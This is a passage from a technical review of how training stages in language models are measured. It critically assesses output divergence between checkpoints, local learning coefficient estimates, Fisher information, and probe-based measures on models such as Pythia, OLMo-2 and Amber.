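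Applied to Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to other public models, the method gives a sense of scale:

| Models compared | Divergence in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training but after warmup | typically 0.05–0.1 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | about 0.01–0.05 |
| Finished 410-million-parameter Pythia models with different seeds | about 0.1 |
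| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 |
| Models before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Models before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |

The last row shows that a large divergence does not have to come from learning. Rounding the weights typically changed the predictions more than Pythia's training did over 1,000 steps.

After step 10,000, the divergence between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints stayed in a narrow range at all model sizes. The measure therefore gives little sign of a boundary between stages late in training, although the effective rank of Pythia's representations switches from rising to falling well after the early steps. The measure is still useful for finding faults. Kishino and colleagues used it to identify the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, and they also excluded a 1-billion-parameter checkpoint with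 anomalous weights.

When a researcher compares only neighbouring checkpoints, a single faulty one can look like a stage boundary. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by comparing groups of checkpoints. They separately averaged the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before and the $L$ checkpoints after each step, then measured the difference between the two averages. The steps with the largest differences are candidate change points.

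One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.15 bits.

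The team first tested the method on changes in the prompt, where the right answer is known. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. The difference in output peaked at 42, as expected. For Pythia models that received only a number as the prompt, it peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer represents smaller numbers in that range as one token and larger ones as two.

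The divergence peaked at different training steps for different prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which change points a researcher finds. But some changes appeared across many prompts and coincided with rapid changes in the weights.

### Novelty and resonance during fine-tuning

Hæstrup and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *From Performance to Process*, followed output distributions through 24 fine-tuning runs. They trained four BERT-type models on three classification tasks, once with the same settings for every model and once with settings tuned for each case. For each training document $j$, they recorded the predicted label probabilities $s_j$ and compared them with those for the previous and next $w = 160$ documents:

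$$N_j = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w}\mathrm{JS}(s_j, s_{j-d}), \qquad T_j = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w}\mathrm{JS}(s_j, s_{j+d}), \qquad R_j = N_j - T_j$$

Novelty, $N$, is high when a prediction differs from recent ones. Transience, $T$, is high when a prediction differs from later ones. Resonance, $R$, is high when a prediction differs from recent ones but resembles later ones.

With shared settings, novelty spiked about 10% of the way through training and then fluctuated similarly across models trained on the same task. With tuned settings, the curves were noisier and had little in common. The study found no clear change points that matched shifts in the learning curves, but it relied on visual inspection rather than a formal test.

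This is weak evidence against output divergence as a detector because the formulas compare predictions for different documents. At a batch size of 64, 160 documents cover only 2.5 training steps, so most of the difference probably comes from the documents rather than from changes in the model. Suppose a model has learned to label positive and negative sentences with complete confidence, and the two labels are equally common. On average, half of the neighbouring documents have the opposite label and contribute 1 bit each, so novelty is 0.5 bits even if the model has stopped changing. Novelty is 0 for a model that always predicts 50–50.

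The similar curves within a task could have the same cause. If the shared settings also included the document order, a run of unusual documents would produce a bump in every curve. A better test would run each checkpoint on a fixed set of documents and compare its prediction for each document with an earlier checkpoint's.

### Vocabulary statistics of generated text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, reported an abrupt change that the loss curve did not show. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

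Hong and Hong then divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. They compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. For the comparison they used the KL divergence from the observed counts to the Poisson distribution and the index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. The dispersion of correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while that of incorrect words did the reverse. They place the change between 230 and 250 on their training axis and interpret it as a reorganisation of the model.

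But a Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline because a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, the counts follow a binomial distribution instead:

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{21\,p(1-p)}{21\,p} = 1-p$$

For incorrect words, the dispersion is $p$, the share of correct words. If $p$ rises from 10% to 90%, the dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect words. The KL divergence of the correct counts from the Poisson distribution also rises, from less than 0.01 bits to about 1.1 bits. The main result therefore follows from the model spelling more words correctly, with no change in how words are arranged. The two measures are also not independent evidence, because both depend only on $p$ in this case.

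Hong and Hong also report that the dispersion of correct words briefly returned towards 1 while their KL divergence peaked, which a steady rise in $p$ would not produce. But the paper does not formally test for a change point, and it dates the change inconsistently, placing it at 230–250 but describing step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as within it. It also uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, although an epoch normally means a full pass through the training text.

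The description of how the team generated text is also unclear. It gives a sampling temperature of 1.0, which means drawing each character at random according to the model's probabilities, but also mentions always choosing the most probable character. The second method often produces loops, which may explain the repeated fragments early in training.

Hong and Hong's continuous measures start from an all-or-nothing label, because one wrong letter usually makes a word incorrect. Their result is therefore still open to the criticism that all-or-nothing scoring creates sudden jumps, though they argue that continuous measures protect it. Comparing the checkpoints' character probabilities on a fixed text would avoid both this problem and the noise from sampling.

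### Location and mechanism

Every layer can affect the output, so a divergence between two checkpoints does not show which part of the network changed. The runs in the seed comparison diverged between steps 256 and 2,000. He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout changes most within this range, so the divergence could come from the readout, the layers below it, or both.

Applying the readout to intermediate layers gives a prediction for each layer, which can narrow down where in the model a change occurred. Kishino and colleagues did this for 50 finished models and found a median divergence of 3.0 bits per byte between neighbouring layers, but the values varied enormously and the predictions from early layers were noisy.

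Similar outputs don't show that two checkpoints work the same way. Swapping two hidden units and all their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Kishino and colleagues found that between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance travelled by Pythia's weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The divergence between outputs grew much more slowly, as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. At these rates, taking ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by about 10 and the output divergence by only 1.4 to 2.1.

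Some of this movement in the weights may have no functional effect, but a model's components can also change roles without changing its answers. For example, the 160-million-parameter Pythia continued to solve the task after one of its heads stopped copying names. To detect such a change, a researcher has to intervene inside the network, and can then use KL divergence to measure how much the intervention alters the output. Evidence for specific mechanisms also has to come from inside the network. *Position* cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found a subnetwork for bigram predictions early in training, which the n-gram curves alone could not have shown.

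## Complexity of the weights: the local learning coefficient and Fisher information

Late in training, Pythia's weights keep moving while its predictions change much less, so many different settings of the weights must give nearly the same predictions. A sender needs fewer bits to describe the model when most small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged than when almost any change raises it, because the sender can specify the weights less precisely. These bits are part of the codelength, but the training loss doesn't include them.

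### Volume and the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this freedom as a volume. Take a minimum of the loss $w^*$ and a small ball of weights around it. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, according to a law from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory:

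$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

With a single weight and an excess loss of $w^2$, the weights within tolerance lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks this interval by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which takes half a bit. Other shapes give other values:

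| Excess loss | Contribution to the coefficient | Second derivative at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | 0 | 0 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100w^2$ | 1/2 | 200 |

The contributions add up if the loss is a sum of such terms, so a model with $d$ weights that all behave like $w^2$ has a coefficient of $d/2$. Neural networks have lower values because many weights have little or no effect near a minimum. For example, if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without changing the loss.

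### Free energy as a codelength

The coefficient also appears in the free energy, which compares regions of weights by how well they explain $n$ examples. For a region $W^*$ around a minimum,

$$F_n = -\ln\int_{W^*} e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\ln n$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss in nats and $\varphi$ is a prior over the weights. The term $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the data, so the integral averages this probability over the region. Its negative logarithm is the codelength of the data under that average. The approximation omits terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$.

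Suppose two regions have coefficients of 20 and 30, and there are 1,000,000 examples. Since $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$, the complexity term in the free energy is $10 \times 13.8 = 138$ nats larger for the second region. The second region has the lower free energy only if its total loss is more than 138 nats lower, or about 0.00014 nats per example.

The balance changes with the amount of data. If the complex solution lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per example, it reduces $F_n$ by $0.001n$ nats through the loss but raises it by $10\ln n$ through its higher coefficient. The simple solution is better up to about 117,000 examples, around which point a Bayesian learner, which weights each region by $e^{-F_n}$, would switch quite abruptly to the complex one. If two regions have the same loss, the learner favors the one with the lower coefficient, which makes the theory a natural candidate for explaining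 grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to that problem.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a preprint, derive the term $\lambda\ln n$ from an explicit message in two parts. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of possible models. The sender first names a model on the grid, then sends the data encoded with it. Models that occupy more of the space of weights get shorter names: a model with volume $V(\epsilon)$ takes $-\ln V(\epsilon)$ nats, apart from a constant. An error of $\epsilon$ per example adds $n\epsilon$ nats to the second part, so a tolerance of about $1/n$ adds only about 1 nat and a finer grid saves little. At that tolerance, the name takes

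$$-\ln V(1/n) \approx \lambda\ln n$$

nats. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their distribution exactly. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the team suggests treating each passage that fills the context window as one example.

The theory also describes Bayesian learning, but language models are trained by gradient descent, which does not calculate a free energy. Applying the theory to training checkpoints is therefore an analogy that needs experimental support.

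### Estimation by sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead add noise to the weights and measure how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the weights $w^*$ at a checkpoint and record the loss.
2. Draw a batch of text and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Take a small step that moves the weights down the gradient, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise.
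4. Record the loss, repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and run several such chains.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by a constant $n\beta$.

In the ideal case, the chain draws weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

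If the pull $\gamma$ is negligible, a weight with an excess loss of $w^2$ or $100w^2$ raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ and adds 1/2 to the estimate. A weight with an excess loss of $w^4$ adds 1/4. These values match the table above.

The researcher has to choose at least five settings. The values below come from a study of a small language model by Hoogland and colleagues, described in the next subsection, and from the work of Urdshals and colleagues on Pythia:

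| Setting | Effect | Small language model | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta$ | how strongly the loss restrains the chain | about 22 | 30 |
| $\gamma$ | how strongly the checkpoint pulls it back | 100 | 300 |
| Step size | distance moved and amount of noise | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.000003, smaller for larger models |
| Chains and steps | amount of sampling | 20 chains of 200 steps | 4 chains of 100 or 200 steps |
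| Batch size | noise in the gradient | 100 | 32 |

If the steps are too large, the estimate can explode, and if they are too small, the chain does not settle. If the pull is too weak, the chain can escape to better weights elsewhere. Settings that work on the final checkpoint may fail on an earlier one. The reported settings are not always clear either, as the paper gives the small model's $\gamma$ as 100 in the text but 200 in its list of settings.

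A strong pull also changes what the estimate measures. For a weight with an excess loss of $\tfrac{k}{2}w^2$, the formula gives a contribution of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta k}{n\beta k+\gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. With the Pythia settings, this is 0.50 for a curvature $k$ of 1,000, 0.25 for a curvature of 10 and 0.05 for a curvature of 1. The estimate therefore mostly counts directions with a curvature above about 10, and it can rise because existing directions become steeper, without any weight coming into use. This may partly explain why the estimates for Pythia are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list as a problem.

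Like influence functions, the local learning coefficient is meant for a minimum of the loss. At an intermediate checkpoint, the sampling chain could continue to improve the model. A strong enough pull toward the checkpoint gives stable estimates in practice, but no theory explains what they measure away from a minimum.

The estimator is accurate for deep linear networks, where researchers can check it against the known coefficient, but no such check exists for large transformers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge, and gives an exact algorithm for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for somewhat larger models, though these are still far smaller than language models.

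*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related volume that can be defined at any checkpoint, not only at a minimum of the loss. It is the volume of the region of weight space where the model's predictions stay within a given KL divergence of the checkpoint's. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint minimizes it. The method also needs only a small number of samples.

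### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) used the coefficient to divide two training runs into stages. The first model was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers, but no feed-forward layers. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each input was a series of pairs $(x, y)$ that followed a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model had to predict $y$ for each new $x$. The rule changed between inputs, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

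The team dated the stages by estimating the coefficient at each checkpoint, smoothing the curve, and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a step where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and falls below a chosen threshold, so a stage is a rise or fall between two plateaus. Arnold and colleagues instead place their change points at the steps where a model's output changes fastest. Such a point would fall in the middle of one of these stages, so boundary dates from the two methods are not directly comparable.

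The team then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched the stages:

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predictions approached bigram statistics |
| Language | 900–6,500 | the model began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token developed |
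| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | after 17,000 | no significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | the model learned to predict values near zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | it learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | it got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrank to zero |
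| Regression | after 320,000 | no significant change found |

Some of these matches are precise. The language model's cross-entropy with bigram statistics reached its lowest point near the first boundary, only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible. Removing positional information barely changed the loss before that boundary but increased it afterward. The matches for induction heads are looser, because the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together during the second stage, before their attention patterns showed it.

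The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, but the last stage split further in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages. However, the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold. The team also chose many of its measures to suit each model and looked for matches with known stages, so some overlap could be coincidence. A stronger test would fix the measures in advance and check whether they change more often at the boundaries than at randomly chosen steps.

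In the language model, the coefficient showed boundaries that were not apparent in the loss. In the regression model, the loss also clearly showed the first two boundaries, so the coefficient added information only about the later ones.

The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth stages. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking normalisation weights made the output insensitive to many other weights. They offer no such explanation for the language model. A fall at constant loss would lower the free energy, but the theory's usual example is a switch to a region with lower loss and a higher coefficient. How gradient descent produces the falls is an open problem.

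### Individual heads and kinds of text

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimate to show where in the network complexity changes. They added noise to the weights of one attention head and kept the other weights fixed. They could also measure the loss on a different body of text, such as computer code, to see how much a head's weights matter for that text.

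They applied both versions to the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. An algorithm that clustered the curves by shape alone matched the heads' functions, which the team had identified from attention patterns and by removing heads. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more common token combinations. Induction heads and heads that match brackets had lower coefficients, as expected if a simple rule takes fewer bits to describe than a long list.

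At the end of training, two induction heads had nearly identical local learning coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. The researchers then removed each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, more of these tokens involved punctuation and other syntax.

To study how heads work together, the team also measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple token combinations. During the third stage, the coefficients on this text began to fall relative to those on ordinary text. Some of the heads with the largest relative falls were first-layer heads that still helped to predict token combinations at the end of training. The team concluded that these heads had moved from handling simple combinations to being part of a circuit across both layers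 that handles more complex ones.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values. The method can detect a change without a labelled property, but the team still needed attention patterns and removal experiments to work out what the heads did.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) extends the approach to small transformers that sort lists of numbers. Urdshals and colleagues cite this paper and the study of individual heads as evidence that changes in the coefficient coincide closely with the emergence of some abilities.

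### Larger models and compression

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The coefficient rose smoothly throughout, except in the three smallest models. Because it never plateaued in the larger models, the method of Hoogland and colleagues would find no stage boundary there in this range. But the range starts after Pythia's first induction heads appear, so it misses the period most like the stages of the small language model.

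The team's main aim was to test the coefficient against practical compression. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with higher coefficients needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints.

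This is useful evidence that the estimates follow some real property of the weights. However, both quantities rise during training, and the team notes that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. A better test would compare models at the same step but with different training settings, as Lau and colleagues did for an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero.

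The size of the effect also does not fit the theory. For a model with $d$ weights, the predicted number of bits per weight is

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

For the largest model, with a coefficient in the hundreds and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is less than a millionth of a bit. Actual rounding needs at least 1 bit per weight, which is enough to choose between only two values. The formula holds only for small tolerances, and the estimated coefficients are probably too low, so the straight lines are an empirical finding and do not confirm the formula.

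Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress by replacing their weight matrices with products of smaller ones, but for the largest model this relationship flattened late in training. The curves for removing attention heads were too uneven to compare with the coefficient.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. It is a matrix with one row and one column per weight:

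$$F(w) = \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla\ln p_w(y\mid x)\,\nabla\ln p_w(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, it gives the KL divergence between the old and new predictions:

$$D(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta \ \text{ nats}$$

Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ this is 0.25, so increasing the weight by 0.1 changes the predictions by about 0.00125 nats. At $p=0.99$ the Fisher information is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Fisher information can therefore fall during training because the model becomes more confident.

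In classical statistics, the Fisher information matrix helps determine how many bits are needed to describe a model, since sensitive weights need more precision. The formula uses the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, so it fails when moving the weights in some direction has no effect on the predictions, because the determinant is then zero. Neural networks have many such directions, so Watanabe's theory replaces curvature with the exponent $\lambda$. Fisher information also cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table of excess losses, because $w^4$ has no curvature at its minimum.

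### Critical periods

The best-known use of Fisher information to divide training into stages is in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto. They borrowed the idea of a critical period from biology. An animal that cannot see properly during a short period early in life may never develop normal vision. The researchers trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first few dozen passes through the data, final accuracy remained lower, even after long training on sharp pictures. A blur introduced later did much less lasting damage.

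They also tracked the trace of the Fisher matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. It rose rapidly early in training and then fell, and the networks were most vulnerable to the blur during the early phase. Achille and colleagues interpreted the trace as a measure of the information in the weights. In their account, a network first takes in information and forms strong connections, then discards some of that information and becomes less able to reorganise.

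The experiments with blur show directly that timing matters. The trace is harder to interpret, because its later fall could partly reflect more confident predictions. The experiments also used image classifiers that saw the same pictures many times, whereas language models see most of their text only once or a few times. Angelica Chen and colleagues provide closer evidence from models that fill in missing words. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Fisher information spiked when these models developed attention patterns that follow syntax.

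### Cost and scale

The full Fisher matrix has $d^2$ entries, far too many to store for a large model, but estimating its trace takes little compute. For each passage, the researcher samples next tokens from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of their log-probability, and adds up its squared entries. Using the next tokens from the text instead would give a different quantity, which also depends on how well the model fits the text.

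The local learning coefficient takes more computation to estimate. With the settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one estimate processes 12,800 passages of 2,048 tokens, the same amount of text as 12.5 training steps. It took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor, so estimates for all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours for their 3-million-parameter model because they ran more and longer chains at many checkpoints. They later reduced this to about 2 hours per run, on a different type of processor, by using fewer chains. These figures exclude the time spent searching for suitable settings.

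| | Trace of Fisher information | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | one gradient per passage, in any order | thousands of gradients, in sequence within each chain |
| Main choices | text and number of passages | text, temperature, pull, step size, number and length of chains |
| Effect of steeper curvature | rises | none in theory, but the estimate can rise |
| Effect of rescaling the weights | can change | none in theory, but the estimate can change |

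The last row matters because weights often grow during training. If a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights before it, making those weights ten times larger leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the weights' Fisher information by 100. Lau and colleagues prove that the true local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. The estimate can change, because its pull towards the checkpoint depends on the ordinary distance between weights.

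The closest test of whether the local learning coefficient is worth the extra computation compares it with the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss and equals the Fisher matrix when the model's predictions match the data exactly. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the coefficient was still rising.

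## Several instruments on the same checkpoints

Comparing the local learning coefficient with the Hessian was informative because Hoogland and colleagues computed both on the same checkpoints of one model. Most of the dates in the earlier sections come from different models, texts and checkpoint spacings, and any of these can move a stage boundary. When a team applies several measures to one run, any disagreement must come from the measures or from how the team applied them.

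### Probes and the information plane on Amber

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on all 360 public checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used five sets of labelled sentences, including true and false answers, toxic and harmless statements, and sentences with and without stereotypes. For each set, they trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint, or 11,520 probes in total. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

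The team also reported two phases on the information plane, which they interpret as fitting followed by compression. They used first-layer activations as the input $X$, a later layer's activations as $T$, and the labels as $Y$. The estimated mutual information between $T$ and $X$ rose and then fell, while the estimate for $T$ and $Y$ kept rising.

However, the probe results and the information plane come from different training runs. For the information plane, the team trained a new model from random weights on the text that Amber saw before its first checkpoint, and saved checkpoints more often. Both phases therefore fall within roughly the first 1/360 of Amber's training, where the probe curve has almost no points. The compression that Conklin and colleagues found in two OLMo2 models lasted for most of training, so it is unlikely to be the same event.

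Nor are the estimates in bits. The team used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities between examples. One table, $K$, holds the similarity of every pair of examples in $T$, and the other, $L$, holds their similarity in $X$ or $Y$. After subtracting row and column averages from both tables, which the tildes indicate, the criterion for $n$ examples is

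$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

The criterion is high when examples that are similar in one table are also similar in the other, so it is a reasonable test of whether two variables are related. But its size also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the input is a normally distributed number, an activation is that number times a weight, and both similarities are Gaussian functions of width 1. The criterion is 0.002 for a weight of 0.1, 0.073 for a weight of 1 and 0.022 for a weight of 10. It rises and then falls as the weight grows, even though the activation determines the input exactly in all three cases. Unless the width of the function is adjusted to the scale of the activations, growing activations alone could produce the apparent compression. The first layer also changes during training, so $X$ is not a fixed reference.

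### Noise tolerance after accuracy levels off

A probe's accuracy can stop rising while the two classes it distinguishes continue to move apart. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to measure this separation without estimating entropy. The method is to train an ordinary linear probe, add random noise to the test activations, and find the lowest noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%. The paper calls this level the critical noise, and calls a representation with a low value fragile.

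If every example lies at distance $m$ from the probe's decision boundary, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the probe correct with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $3.9m$, so the critical noise is proportional to the distance in this simple case. Real examples lie at different distances, and the study's noise levels are roughly a factor of three apart, so the measurements are coarser than the formula.

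The study covers 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one for every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probe had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, accuracy barely changed after step 4,000, while the critical noise fell by almost three quarters:

| Average over layers | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
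|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Critical noise in raw units | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise after rescaling the activations | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The last row shows the author's own correction. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 8 also multiplies their distances from the boundary by 8, which raises the critical noise without making the label easier to read. In this model, typical activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint and repeated the test. The decline after step 4,000 disappeared. Before rescaling, late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early layers, but afterward they tolerated only up to about twice as much. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, tolerance no longer increased with depth.

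Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaled noise for comparing layers and raw noise for comparisons within one layer, including between checkpoints. The second recommendation seems to conflict with the table. If rescaling the noise removes a trend over training, the size of the activations must have changed between checkpoints, so comparing checkpoints requires rescaled noise even within one layer.

After the correction, there is still some evidence that noise tolerance adds information. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the model from step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on texts by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74–75% for all three. After rescaling, the critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference between the repeated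 statements and the stories was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. Each text had only one fine-tuning run, so the result is promising but needs to be replicated.

The same checkpoints also show how much a date depends on the probe's sentences. Average accuracy first reached 70% at these steps:

| What distinguishes the sentences | First step at 70% | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
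| One morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Mild words whose moral meaning depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical form | 6,000 | 59% |

The date is earlier when a pair's individual words reveal more about the label. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the third probe had found more than vocabulary by training it on three kinds of sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of their distinguishing words. The probe's accuracy rose from near chance to about 82% by step 9,000, while a classifier based on word counts reached about 60%. This is evidence that the way the model represents context changed, and it came from an extra test on the same probe rather than from a different kind of measure.

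The experiments took about six hours on a laptop. A probe's test loss and codelength are the obvious measures to compare with noise tolerance, since both can also keep changing after accuracy levels off.

### Readable, reflected in the answer, and steerable

Noise tolerance, like probe accuracy, does not show whether the model uses the information. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed three quantities together in Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The study used eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000 and four families of tasks, each with a designated answer token. At every checkpoint, Xun measured:

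1. how well a linear probe could read the target from one layer,
2. how well the model's own preference for the answer token matched the correct label,
3. how much that preference changed after adding the probe's direction to the layer's activations.

The first two scores are the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.990 at every size from the first checkpoint onwards. The models' own preferences took far longer to become informative:

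| Model | Step 4,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.478 | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.968 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.493 | 0.775 | 0.896 |
| 12 billion | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.909 |

The scores do not clearly support Xun's conclusion that larger models show the information in their answers later in training. The models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters both first scored above 0.9 at the last checkpoint, and the smallest model in the table had the lowest final score.

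For the third measurement, Xun compared the effect of the probe's direction with the effects of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe direction's effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. Five fell outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance if the direction had no effect. Four of the five were negative, meaning the edit pushed the model away from the right answer, and all four occurred at step 1,000 or 2,000. The effects at those two steps are negative for all six models, although most are small. This consistency is better evidence of an early harmful effect than the four significant results alone. The only significant positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had vanished by step 16,000.

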